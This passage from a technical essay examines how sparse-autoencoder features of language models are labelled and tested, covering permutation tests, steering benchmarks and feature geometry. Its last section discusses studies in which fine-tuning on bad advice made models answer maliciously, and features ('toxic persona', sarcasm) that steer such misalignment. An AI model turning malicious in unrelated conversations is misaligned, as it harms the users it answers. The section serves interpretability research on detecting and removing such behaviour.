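The equivalent for a feature is three columns next to each token: its probability with the feature acting, its log ratio and the DP of its rise. An effect with a high DP can still be real. The patchy feature does promote " ice" in the freezer manual, but anyone who sees " ice" in its token list will expect the feature to promote it elsewhere too. Liu and Deng used one prompt for each feature in their ablation test, so we can't tell from their results which features are steady and which are patchy.

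### Shuffle whole documents

With only ten documents, the steady feature's pattern could conceivably be luck. To judge this, we have to decide what counts as one independent observation. *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) shows how much the p-value can depend on that decision, using a made-up example with two corpora of ten texts each, at 2,000 words per text. A word occurs 130 times in the target corpus, with 66 of those occurrences in just two texts, and 22 times in the reference corpus. The log-likelihood test treats all 40,000 words as independent and gives a p-value below $10^{-16}$. A Wilcoxon rank sum test, which uses one rate per text, gives 0.022.

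Real texts show the same problem. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) compared 919 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from 2001 to 2010 with 925 from the decade before. By the usual log-likelihood test, about 40% of the 193,170 different words were significant at the 5% level. Mildenberger then shuffled the transcripts between the two groups at random 100 times, so that any remaining differences were due to chance. Only about 5% of words should have been significant, but in most of the shuffles far more were. A name like "Simon" may come up thirty times in one debate and never in the next, so moving a single transcript can change a group's count a lot.

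If a feature's effects on " ice" correlate at 0.3 between contexts from the same document, then 1,000 contexts from ten documents give about as precise an estimate of the average effect as 33 independent contexts would.

Mildenberger's remedy is to shuffle whole documents many times and see how often chance alone produces a score as high as the real one. This works directly for comparing documents where a feature is active with documents where it isn't. In a switching experiment, every document appears in both runs, so the natural adaptation is to swap the two runs within a document:

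1. For each token, average the change in probability over the contexts in each document, which gives one number per document.
2. Average these numbers over the documents.
3. Toss a coin for each document. On tails, reverse the sign of its number for every token, as if the runs with and without the feature had changed places.
4. Average again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. Compute the p-value for each token:

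$$p = \frac{(\text{shuffles with an average at least as high as the real one}) + 1}{(\text{number of shuffles}) + 1}$$

Adding 1 counts the real result as one of the shuffles, so the p-value can never be zero.

For the steady feature, only one of the 1,024 possible patterns of heads and tails gives an average as high as the real one, so $p$ is about 0.001. For the patchy feature, only the coin for the freezer manual affects the average, so $p$ is 0.5. Tossing a separate coin for each context would have given the patchy feature a $p$ of $2^{-100}$, because all 100 contexts in the manual have effects with the same sign.

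The probabilities are exact, so the patchy feature certainly affected predictions in the manual. The p-value concerns only whether the average effect would have the same sign in new documents. The test assumes that, without a general tendency, rises and falls of the same size would be equally likely.

The best unit isn't always a document. Egbert, Burch and Biber, in *Lexical dispersion and corpus design*, found that a word's dispersion depends strongly on how the corpus is divided, and recommend using parts that are meaningful for the research question. For prompts built from templates, the template is probably the right unit, since fifty prompts that differ only in one name aren't fifty independent observations. Copies of the same licence text should also count as one document.

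### Many tokens, many features

Testing each of Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens at the 5% level would give about 12,800 false positives for a feature with no consistent effect on any token. Repeating this for all 65,536 features of an SAE would give about 840 million.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. If we test one feature against the whole vocabulary, a token needs a p-value below 0.0000002. Reaching that requires at least 23 documents, even if all of them agree, and over five million shuffles. Correcting for every feature as well requires at least 39 documents. The dashboard feature may not appear in that many, since it is active at only about ninety positions in Neuronpedia's sample.

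Linguists rarely correct for testing many words at once. In the Clinton and Trump speeches, Gries counts 2,597 keywords at the usual cutoff and 567 after Holm's correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni's. Even 567 is likely too many, because the test still treats words as independent.

There are cheaper ways to handle the problem:

- **Compare with the highest score in each shuffle.** Divide each token's average by its standard error over the documents, and record the highest result for any token in each shuffle. A token passes if its real score beats 95% of these maxima. A thousand shuffles are enough. Because one coin toss applies to all tokens, the method also takes into account that the six forms of "dashboard" rise and fall together.
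- **Choose the tokens on one half of the documents and test them on the other.** With twenty candidate tokens, nine documents can be enough. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) applies this idea to features. The researchers chose 71 features of Pythia-410M using 18 contexts, then measured the effects of ablation on 18 separate clusters of contexts, where 57 of the features were active. They also resampled whole clusters to get their confidence intervals.
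- **Limit the share of false positives.** The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no higher than 0.05 times its rank divided by $m$, and accepts everything up to there. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results are then false. This suits a survey of thousands of features, where a few mistakes do little harm.

A p-value is still a poor way to rank tokens. Mildenberger recommends using significance to filter the list and effect size to order it. For features, that means dropping tokens whose effect doesn't generalize, then ranking the rest by whichever statistic suits the purpose.

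### The shape of a feature's effects

These tests examine one token at a time. Hoang and colleagues measured how much the whole vector of logit changes varies between contexts. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), removes a feature in up to 64 contexts and compares the logits each time with those from the SAE's full reconstruction. Each context gives one vector, and a feature's vectors form a cloud.

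They scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts. For $n$ contexts with scaled vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the main score is the average cosine between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

FEGA then puts the feature in the first of these classes that fits:

- **One direction** (a "directed ray"): $C$ is at least 0.80, so the feature changes the logits in much the same way in every context.
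- **One axis:** the changes lie along one line, but the feature raises in some contexts what it lowers in others.
- **Several directions:** the contexts fall into two to four groups, each with a direction of its own.
- **Low-dimensional:** a few directions, at most eight, account for most of the changes, or for most of the variation around their average.
- **Diffuse:** the changes spread over many directions.

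Some features fit none of these, and Hoang and colleagues call their geometry undefined. They don't classify features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

The features come from three kinds of SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. A ReLU SAE has no fixed limit on how many features can be active. A TopK SAE keeps only the few strongest features at each position. A Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE applies the limit across a batch of positions rather than at each one, and trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

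Hoang and colleagues used five tasks to choose features. In Literal Sequence Copying, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed the sequence the first time. In Word Content, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, and the model has to find one of the groups among distractors and give its label. PrOntoQA uses invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". Token Translation gives a few translated words and asks for the translation of another. RAVEL tests knowledge of facts, here which country a city is in.

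For the first four tasks, Hoang and colleagues kept features that were active in at least 90% of the prompts, regardless of wording. This left 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. They call these features pointer-like because they seem to support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. One set consists of the nine features whose joint removal ruined the model's accuracy at labelling words. In all twelve combinations, removing the chosen features did more damage than removing equally active ones. For RAVEL, they used a learned mask to find features that control which country the model names, and they call these value-like.

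This is how the features with enough contexts divide up. The pointer-like column pools four tasks and three SAEs, and counts a feature once for each task that selected it:

| | Pointer-like | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One direction | 3 (1.3%) | 5 (0.1%) | 14 (1.2%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| One axis or several directions | 0 | 12 (0.2%) | 11 (0.9%) | 3 (0.2%) |
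| Low-dimensional | 3 (1.3%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 1,860 (24.1%) | 277 (23.7%) | 452 (25.8%) |
| Undefined | 159 (66.5%) | 4,760 (61.7%) | 441 (37.8%) | 759 (43.4%) |

Only 28 of these 10,871 cases act as a single stable direction. Of the 80 pointer-like cases that FEGA could classify, 74 are diffuse. A natural explanation, offered by Hoang and colleagues, is that copying "apple" and copying "car" require changes to different logits. Value-like features are low-dimensional much more often, but they are no more likely to have a single direction. Their targets may also be less fixed than the name suggests, since a feature that helps the model recall any city's country has to promote different countries for different cities.

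The cutoff of 0.80 is strict. If a share $f$ of each vector's squared length lies along a common direction and the rest points somewhere new each time, the average cosine is $f$. A feature with half of its effect in common would score only 0.5 and fail the test. FEGA also gives every token's logit equal weight, so changes among thousands of tokens that the model would never produce can make a cloud look diffuse, even if the changes in probability are consistent. I would want to see the same analysis with tokens weighted by probability before concluding that stable effects are this rare.

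Scaling the vectors removes differences in size, so a feature whose effect is a hundred times larger in one context than in any other can still count as having one direction. Hoang and colleagues flag such features separately, when the standard deviation of the sizes exceeds their mean. The results also cover only one layer, about halfway through the model. In layers closer to the output, more of a feature's effect is direct, and the direct effect has nearly the same direction in every context, so more features should have a single direction there.

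### What a token list can still describe

A top-token list made from an average over contexts can look clean even when it describes little of what the feature does. Suppose only a tenth of a feature's effect, measured by squared length, lies along a common direction ($f = 0.1$). In an average over 64 contexts, the common part keeps its squared length of 0.1, while the rest mostly cancels, leaving about 0.9/64, or 0.014. The top tokens would then mainly reflect the common direction and might well make sense. In any single context, though, 90% of the effect would lie in other directions. $C$ is easy to report next to the list, and a reader who sees a low value will know not to expect these tokens in a particular context.

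A list of tokens is the wrong way to describe a feature that supports copying. Suppose a feature raises the probability of the correct word from 0.5 to 0.9 in 50 contexts, and the correct word is different in each. Each word then gains only 0.008 on average across the contexts, with a DP of 0.98, and a permutation test would reject all 50. If we instead score the role "the word that followed this sequence last time", it gains 0.4 in every context. Scoring roles requires a guess about what the feature does, so it works better for testing a hypothesis than for finding one.

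### The same token in another SAE

Single-token features should be the easiest case because their targets are known. Cho and colleagues ablated them at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating them lowered their token's logit significantly more than ablating similarly active features did, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B, where the effects were small.

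A lower logit doesn't always push the token out of the running. Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens at the SAE's own layer and counted how often the token's rank stayed within about twice its earlier value:

| Model | SAE family | Token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 91% |
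| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 96% |

They conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, meaning that when one is removed, others make up for it. But no model in the study has both LlamaScope and another family, so the difference could come from the models. The features also appear redundant only on this measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature typically lowered the token's final logit by 0.37, more than ten times as much as in any Gemma combination.

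The comparisons within one model are more convincing. Across 627 pairs of features matched by token and layer, removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, while removing the GemmaScope feature lowered it by 196. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the token's logit by 2.72 with one SAE and 0.38 with the other. The disruption spread similarly far into later layers under both SAEs for 93% of code and mathematics tokens but only 29% of function words.

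The size of an ablation effect also depends on how many features the SAE can use at once. In TopK SAEs for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average drop in the token's logit was 0.152 when 25 features could be active and 0.036 when 100 could, probably because the effect was spread across more features. It therefore makes sense to repeat the measurement with a second SAE before attributing the size of the effect to the model.

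## Test the description against the model's behaviour

Repeating a measurement with a second SAE can confirm an effect, but it can't show whether "ice, frost, frozen" describes the feature better than "the, ice, a". To compare two ranking statistics, researchers have to use their lists to predict something the lists weren't made from. So far, they have mostly run such tests on natural-language descriptions, checking whether a description predicts which texts activate the feature or what the model writes when someone increases the feature's activation.

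### Guess the input, guess the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran both tests on about 12,000 features: 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B, 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. The descriptions came from the texts that activate a feature most, from its logit readout, or from TokenChange, the average change in logits when the feature is amplified in random text.

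In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the second five. A description that is too broad can still pass. If a feature responds only to "cat" and the description is "animals", one sentence about a cat in the first five is enough, because the second five aren't about animals.

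In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature and two random other features, and have the model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think". Each feature gets 12 short texts, from three prompts and four clamping values (two positive and two negative). GPT-4o mini then reads the description and the three sets of texts and picks the set that matches. Guessing would be right a third of the time. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

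| Features | Activating examples | Logit readout | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, feedforward layers | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feedforward layers | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

The margins of error are two to three points. The rates also include lucky guesses. If the judge recognizes some features and guesses on the rest, a rate of 56.5% means it recognized about 35% of the features, and 49.2% means about 24%.

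On the output test, the two output-based methods beat activating examples for Gemma's residual features, but the three methods practically tied for GPT-2's. Gur-Arieh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the output-based methods did better for every model. On the input test, activating examples did clearly better. Combining the methods worked best overall, and for Gemma-2 the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests.

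The comparison between the logit readout and TokenChange is the closest thing here to a test of two token rankings. The differences are small, and each method does better in some cases. The lists also differ in length, because the explainer model was given the top and bottom 50 tokens from the readout but only the top and bottom 20 from TokenChange. Both methods rank tokens by logit change, so the comparison doesn't test statistics that take a token's probability into account.

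### Two descriptions of one feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two descriptions, one from activating text and one from the logit readout, for each of 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the readout gave a more general idea than the text did (which they call abstraction), and in another 23%, the two combined into a fuller description (composition). For example, one feature is active in text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

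*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less overlap. Among 215 Gemma-2-2B features with well-supported descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions had the same meaning for 29.3%, related but different meanings for 63.7%, and no established connection for 7%. One feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". Another responds to "progress" and promotes "whilst" and "enquiry". The line between "same" and "related" is partly subjective, and two researchers who independently sorted 40 features agreed on only 70% of them. The difference between 41% and 29.3% therefore means little, but in both studies most features needed more than one description.

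A token list can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which had never activated on Neuronpedia's sample of text, and built prompts from their readout and TokenChange lists. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of those in the feedforward layers. For 73% of the revived features, a single token right after the start-of-text marker was enough to activate the feature.

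So "dead" often meant only that the sample lacked the right words. The result is weaker evidence that the lists are accurate, because each feature had about 1,600 chances to activate, and a lone token at the start of a text is an unusual input that might activate many features. Testing prompts made from random tokens would show how many dead features activate by luck.

### What the judge and the explainer can hide

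Gur-Arieh and colleagues say their output test is fairly noisy and their methods are sensitive to prompt wording. The judge compared well with three graduate students on 100 features. But its instructions are to look for the description's literal words as well as its themes, so a description with the right keywords can pass even if its idea is wrong.

The explainer model is a bigger problem for anyone comparing ranking statistics. Given " skew", " outliers", "qr" and "uers", it will probably write something about lopsided data, with or without the fragments "qr" and "uers". A statistic that removes those fragments therefore scores no better. The model can also produce a theme for a list that has none, which may be why Wu, Yuan and colleagues' method seemed to explain never-active features as often as the others.

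In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model, though the gap was wider for small models. The random copies' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe.

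A high score in this test shows only that a description fits the feature's activations, not that the model learned the feature or uses it. A test of descriptions therefore needs a baseline where there are no learned features to find.

### Does a good description predict steering?

If a description is right about a feature's effect, amplifying the feature should make the model write about that topic. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* tests this with two scores based on the top 20 tokens of the logit readout. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature after the prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that now ranks highest. With $p$ as its probability, $r$ as its rank and $V$ as the size of the vocabulary, the score is the change in

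$$\Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is 0.9996 even for a token ranked 100th. The output score is therefore almost equal to Delta P for one token.

Few of the 6,800 features tested in Gemma-2 2B and 9B had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. In the layers between, both scores were low.

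A feature's top-token list can be coherent and still not show which words the feature makes the model write. The top five tokens of one layer-8 feature are all forms of "primary", and its input score is 0.82. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, whose top token is "contact", made the model write "lenses".

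These are collocates in the linguist's sense. The researchers used a corpus of web text to measure the PMI between the words the model wrote and the top token of the list, and it was clearly higher for features with high input scores. For these features, the top token is the node word and the model writes its collocates. A list based on measured probabilities would presumably have "school" near the top.

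The researchers tested steering on AxBench, a public benchmark in which a language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The benchmark score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave benchmark scores of 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-it and 0.470 at layer 31. The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. However, their own rerun without the filter gave 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself improved the scores by 86% and 21%. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scores about 1.07.

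Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe features from activating text and predict which new texts would activate them. Prediction accuracy correlated only weakly with steering scores (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.298), so of two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time.

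The relation almost disappeared ($\tau = 0.08$) when Wang and colleagues kept only features that change the model's confidence a lot. They measure this as the change in the log-probability of the model's top token, so computing it requires no description of the feature. They report that selecting features this way beats selecting them by output score by 52.52%, but that figure is the difference between two average gains over no selection, 128% and 75%. Compared directly, the steering scores are 13 to 41% higher than with the output score. They also tried several subsets of features and kept the one that steered best for each SAE, which inflates the result.

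Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) are much more optimistic in *Steering LLMs?* about labels that come from activations. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag with the features that were active in posts with that tag but not in others. The 50 best matches per forum steered Gemma-2-9B-it well. On several forums, they scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but below prompting.

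The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared averages over all kinds of automatically described features, while Jørgensen and Hansen picked the best matches between features and popular topics. Part of Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement probably comes from the topics being simple, since prompting also scored higher with these labels. An activation-based label can predict a feature's effect, but the typical automatic label doesn't do so reliably.

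The studies also disagree about the output score:

| Study | Model | Effect of filtering by output score |
|---|---|---|
| *SAEs Are Good for Steering* | Gemma-2-9B-it | 21 to 86% better |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B, Gemma-2-9B | 71 to 80% better |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma-2-9B-it | slightly better |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | about 6% worse |

The studies used different SAEs, layers, instructions, judges and rules for choosing the strength, so it's hard to tell which of these matters. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to texts that were plainly about the concept. A steering score that depends this much on the set-up is a poor way to detect small differences between ranking statistics.

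Even a single feature can have different effects at different steering strengths, so testing only one strength can miss some of them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that seemed, from its activating texts, to be about disclaimers such as "as an AI". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. With 500 units of the feature's direction added (about a third of the typical length of the activations), the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these texts were fully coherent. At 1,000 units, the disclaimers were gone.

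### Free text in place of a list

A free-text description can express things that a list of tokens can't, such as "after a word about tourism, promotes holiday destinations" or "promotes the word that followed this sequence last time". But it is harder to score, because someone has to decide which tokens fit it.

Liu and colleagues have a language model decide. They amplify the feature in text that activates it and keep the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. The judge marks the tokens that fit the description, and the score is

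$$\frac{(\text{rises of promoted tokens that fit}) - (\text{falls of suppressed tokens that fit})}{\text{all rises}}$$

Suppose the logits of "cute", "lovely" and "puppy" rise by 3, 2 and 1, and that of "fierce" falls by 2. The description "affectionate words" fits the first two and scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" fits them too, but it also fits "fierce", so it scores (5 − 2)/6, or 0.5. The score subtracts for demoted tokens because an earlier version counted only promoted ones, and a vague description that covered everything did very well.

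The DAFI agent writes a description, checks its score and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Its descriptions scored an average of 66.7% on 100 Gemma features, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange descriptions. The comparison favours DAFI, because it optimises the same score used to compare the two methods and can even change the prompts that produce the logit changes. TokenChange makes one attempt, using only random text. The score also weights tokens by logit change, so it has the same rare-token bias as the log ratio, and a description can get a perfect score for thirty tokens that the model would almost never write.

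### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have tested the ranking statistics against each other on the same features, although all the tools exist. The experiment could work like this:

1. Take 400 SAE features from different layers of two models, one with tied embeddings and one without. Each feature should be active in at least 60 documents.
2. Record the next-token probabilities with and without the feature in one context per document. Repeat this with the feature amplified to two fixed KL divergences.
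3. Using half of the documents, make a list of ten promoted tokens with each statistic: the logit readout, the log ratio, the smoothed ratio, two-cell $G^2$ and Delta P.
4. Make each list a second time with the forms of a word merged.
5. Use each list to predict the probabilities in the other half of the documents.

For the last step, let $x_v$ be a listed token's average log ratio (in natural logarithms) in the first half of the documents, and set $x_v = 0$ for every token that isn't on the list. The predicted probability in a new context is

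$$\hat p_v = \frac{q_v\, e^{x_v}}{\sum_u q_u\, e^{x_u}}$$

and the list's score is the share of the change that it explains:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{contexts}} \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p)}{\sum_{\text{contexts}} \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and an empty list scores 0. A list scores below 0 if its tokens behave so differently in new documents that predicting no change would have been better. The values of $x_v$ come from the same measurements for all lists, so the lists differ only in which tokens they include. In the merged lists, all forms of a word share one ratio.

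In the earlier example with four tokens, if a new context shows the same changes, listing only " ice" explains 65% of the change. Listing only " the" explains 19%, " icicle" 15% and "zzle" 0.1%. $G^2$ ranks the tokens in the same order because $G^2$ and this test both use KL divergences, so the test favours $G^2$.

Any other score would favour some statistic too. The total rise in probability of the listed tokens favours Delta P, and their average log ratio favours the log ratio. It makes sense to report all three scores, and to treat a good result as evidence for a statistic only when the score doesn't favour it.

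| Choice | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Logit readout | It explains about as much as the measured lists, even in early layers, so the extra runs are unnecessary. |
| Log ratio | It explains as much as $G^2$. This could happen if common tokens change unpredictably between documents while rare ones rise by a steady factor. |
| Two-cell $G^2$ | It explains the most and also comes close to the best on the other two scores. |
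| Delta P | It explains as much as $G^2$, because most features act mainly on common tokens. |
| Smoothed ratio | A single $k$, chosen on other features, explains about as much as $G^2$ and gives lists that readers understand better. |
| Merged forms | Ten words explain more than an unmerged list with the same total number of tokens, and features for capitals or spaces don't lose out. |

If the difference between two statistics has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across features, testing 400 features gives a standard error of one point for the average difference. That is usually enough to detect a real difference of three points.

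Measuring how well readers understand a list requires a separate test. A person or a language model sees only the list and two equally common tokens that aren't on it, and has to say which one the feature clearly promoted in new documents. Random guessing is right half the time. The same test works for free-text descriptions. Replacing three of the list's ten tokens with random ones shows how much a language model compensates for bad lists. If it scores just as well, it is filling in the gaps from its own knowledge, and its scores can't distinguish a clean ranking from a slightly noisy one.

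Both tests should include random directions of the same length as the features' contributions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that adding random directions at high strength reduced the model's lexical diversity by about a third. Random directions may also do well on the first test, because adding any fixed vector changes the logits in a fairly regular way. Readers should do no better than chance with them on the second test. If readers beat chance as often with random directions as with real features, the lists are predictable but have no particular meaning.

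## Apply the measures to safety-relevant features

People may remove, strengthen or monitor a feature because it is labeled "deception", "refusal", "harm" or "bias". If the label comes from the wrong ranking, those decisions can make a model less safe.

### One feature with two labels

Suppose a chat model receives a dangerous request, and one feature is active just before the reply. These invented numbers compare the first token of the reply with and without the feature:

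| Token | Without | With | Log ratio | Delta P | Share of the change ($G^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.200 | 0.405 | 1.02 | **0.205** | **70%** |
| "Sure" | 0.300 | 0.223 | −0.43 | −0.077 | 11% |
| " weapon" | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 3.9 | 0.00014 | 0.1% |
| " poison" | 0.000005 | 0.00009 | **4.2** | 0.00009 | 0.1% |

A list sorted by log ratio or logit change starts with " poison" and " weapon", so most readers would call this a harm feature. Delta P and $G^2$ put "Sorry" first, which makes it a refusal feature. Someone who trusted the first label and removed the feature to make the model safer would halve the chance that the model apologizes.

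Both lists are accurate. The feature may well represent dangerous topics, and later layers may respond to it by starting a refusal. But a label can support several different claims, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature promotes these words. | Token probabilities with and without the feature, in many contexts |
| The feature causes this behaviour. | Whole responses with the feature amplified and removed, compared with other features at a similar strength |
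| The model is safe, because no feature has an alarming token list. | No token list can support this claim. |

### Feature 2896

The 2024 study that introduced token set enrichment also used it to look for gender-related features in GPT-2 small. It scored each feature on two token sets, the 300 most common American boys' names and the 300 most common girls' names. Feature 2896 scored high for boys' names but not for girls', so the obvious label was "promotes boys' names".

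On inspection, however, the common boys' names were not the most promoted tokens. Titles such as "Mr" and less common male names also had high scores, and the ten lowest scores belonged mostly to words associated with women. The researchers concluded that the feature clearly had to do with gender but wasn't really about names. The skewness of its scores would not have revealed the suppressed words either, because the distribution had no long left tail.

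The library of token sets didn't include male titles, so the test couldn't suggest them. A similar problem affected feature 18206, which the test marked for girls' names. Many of the feature's other promoted tokens, such as " Nicole" and " Louise", were also girls' names but weren't in the top 300.

These results don't show that feature 2896 makes GPT-2 biased. The feature often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his", where the next pronoun probably refers to the same man, so making " she" less likely there may be good prediction. To show bias, a researcher would need to test the feature on sentences that leave the person's gender open, such as "The surgeon put down the scalpel, and then". If the feature isn't active in such sentences, it can't bias the model's predictions there.

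If the feature is active, the choice of statistic matters again. Suppose the feature raises the total probability of male words from 0.30 to 0.36 and lowers that of female words from 0.10 to 0.06. Male words become only 1.2 times as likely, but the odds of a male word over a female one double, from 3 to 6. The odds are the better measure for a question about bias because they compare the two groups directly.

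### Token lists for misaligned personas

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* interprets safety-relevant features partly by the tokens they promote. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow field, such as car maintenance, and the model became malicious in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

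Here are four of the ten, with some of the top tokens from their logit readouts:

| Feature | Label | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | "/car", "allot", "killing", "attackers", "executions" |
| #89 | sarcastic advice | "align", "Spe", "preferably", "mission", "compose" |
| #31 | sarcasm/satire | "fake", "Pam", "fake", "pretend", "Pret", "Fake" |
| #269 | scathing review | "miserable", "pathetic", "utterly", "dreadful" |

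The list for #10 suggests violence, but only after the first two tokens. The list for #89 looks harmless, yet #89 is one of the four features that steer misalignment most strongly. The nastiest words are in the list for #269, which is active in bad reviews and isn't among those four. Someone choosing which features to investigate from these lists would probably look at #269 and skip #89.

The lists do not appear to be corrected for token frequency, and they count forms of a word separately, so "fake" appears three times for #31. Merging the forms would free two places on that list, and smoothing would probably remove "/car" in most contexts. Neither change is likely to help with #89, which is most active in long passages of sarcastic bad advice, because sarcasm uses ordinary words. The SAE is also at the model's middle layer, so the readout leaves out everything the second half of the model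 does with the feature.

The researchers used other evidence besides the lists. For #10, they also looked at the text that activates the feature, which includes quotes from morally dubious characters and prompts asking the model to play an uncensored persona. Amplifying the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

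They also ran a test that comes close to a keyness measurement. They amplified #10 in the original GPT-4o and measured how the loss changed on texts with good and bad advice. The loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. The change in loss is therefore

$$\text{loss with the feature} - \text{loss without it} = -\,\text{average of } \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

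where $v$ is the actual next token at each position. This is the log ratio again, averaged over tokens that occur in the text rather than over the whole vocabulary, so tokens that hardly ever appear can't dominate it. It also includes the effects through later layers. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. That is much better evidence than the token list that #10 makes bad advice more likely.

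OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several relate to the persona of a helpful assistant, and OpenAI found that they causally contribute to aligned behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses attribution to estimate how much each feature contributes to a given output.

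### Most suspicious labels do not predict the behaviour

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the persona experiment on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They picked about 30 suspicious features per model from those whose activation had shifted most, using feature labels rather than token lists directly. They took the labels from Neuronpedia or had GPT-5-mini write them from text that activated each feature.

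Only 20% of these features caused misalignment when amplified. The size of a feature's activation shift did not predict how well it steered. Still, the labels were far better than nothing. Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model from the same pool of shifted features and took each one's highest misalignment rate with at most 10% incoherent answers. These are the averages:

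| Model | Features with suspicious labels | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The random features make this a stronger test than most because they rule out the possibility that pushing the model hard in any direction would make it malicious. The strongest result, a misalignment rate of 62% from one feature of Gemma 3 27B, is less certain than it looks because it comes from 30 answers to each of eight questions and is the highest rate among the many features and strengths tested.

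Vetter and colleagues also found that the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 could not be used to remove it consistently from the fine-tuned models. A feature that can make a model malicious when amplified is therefore not necessarily the reason a particular model is malicious. Removing or reversing the feature in that model tests whether it is.

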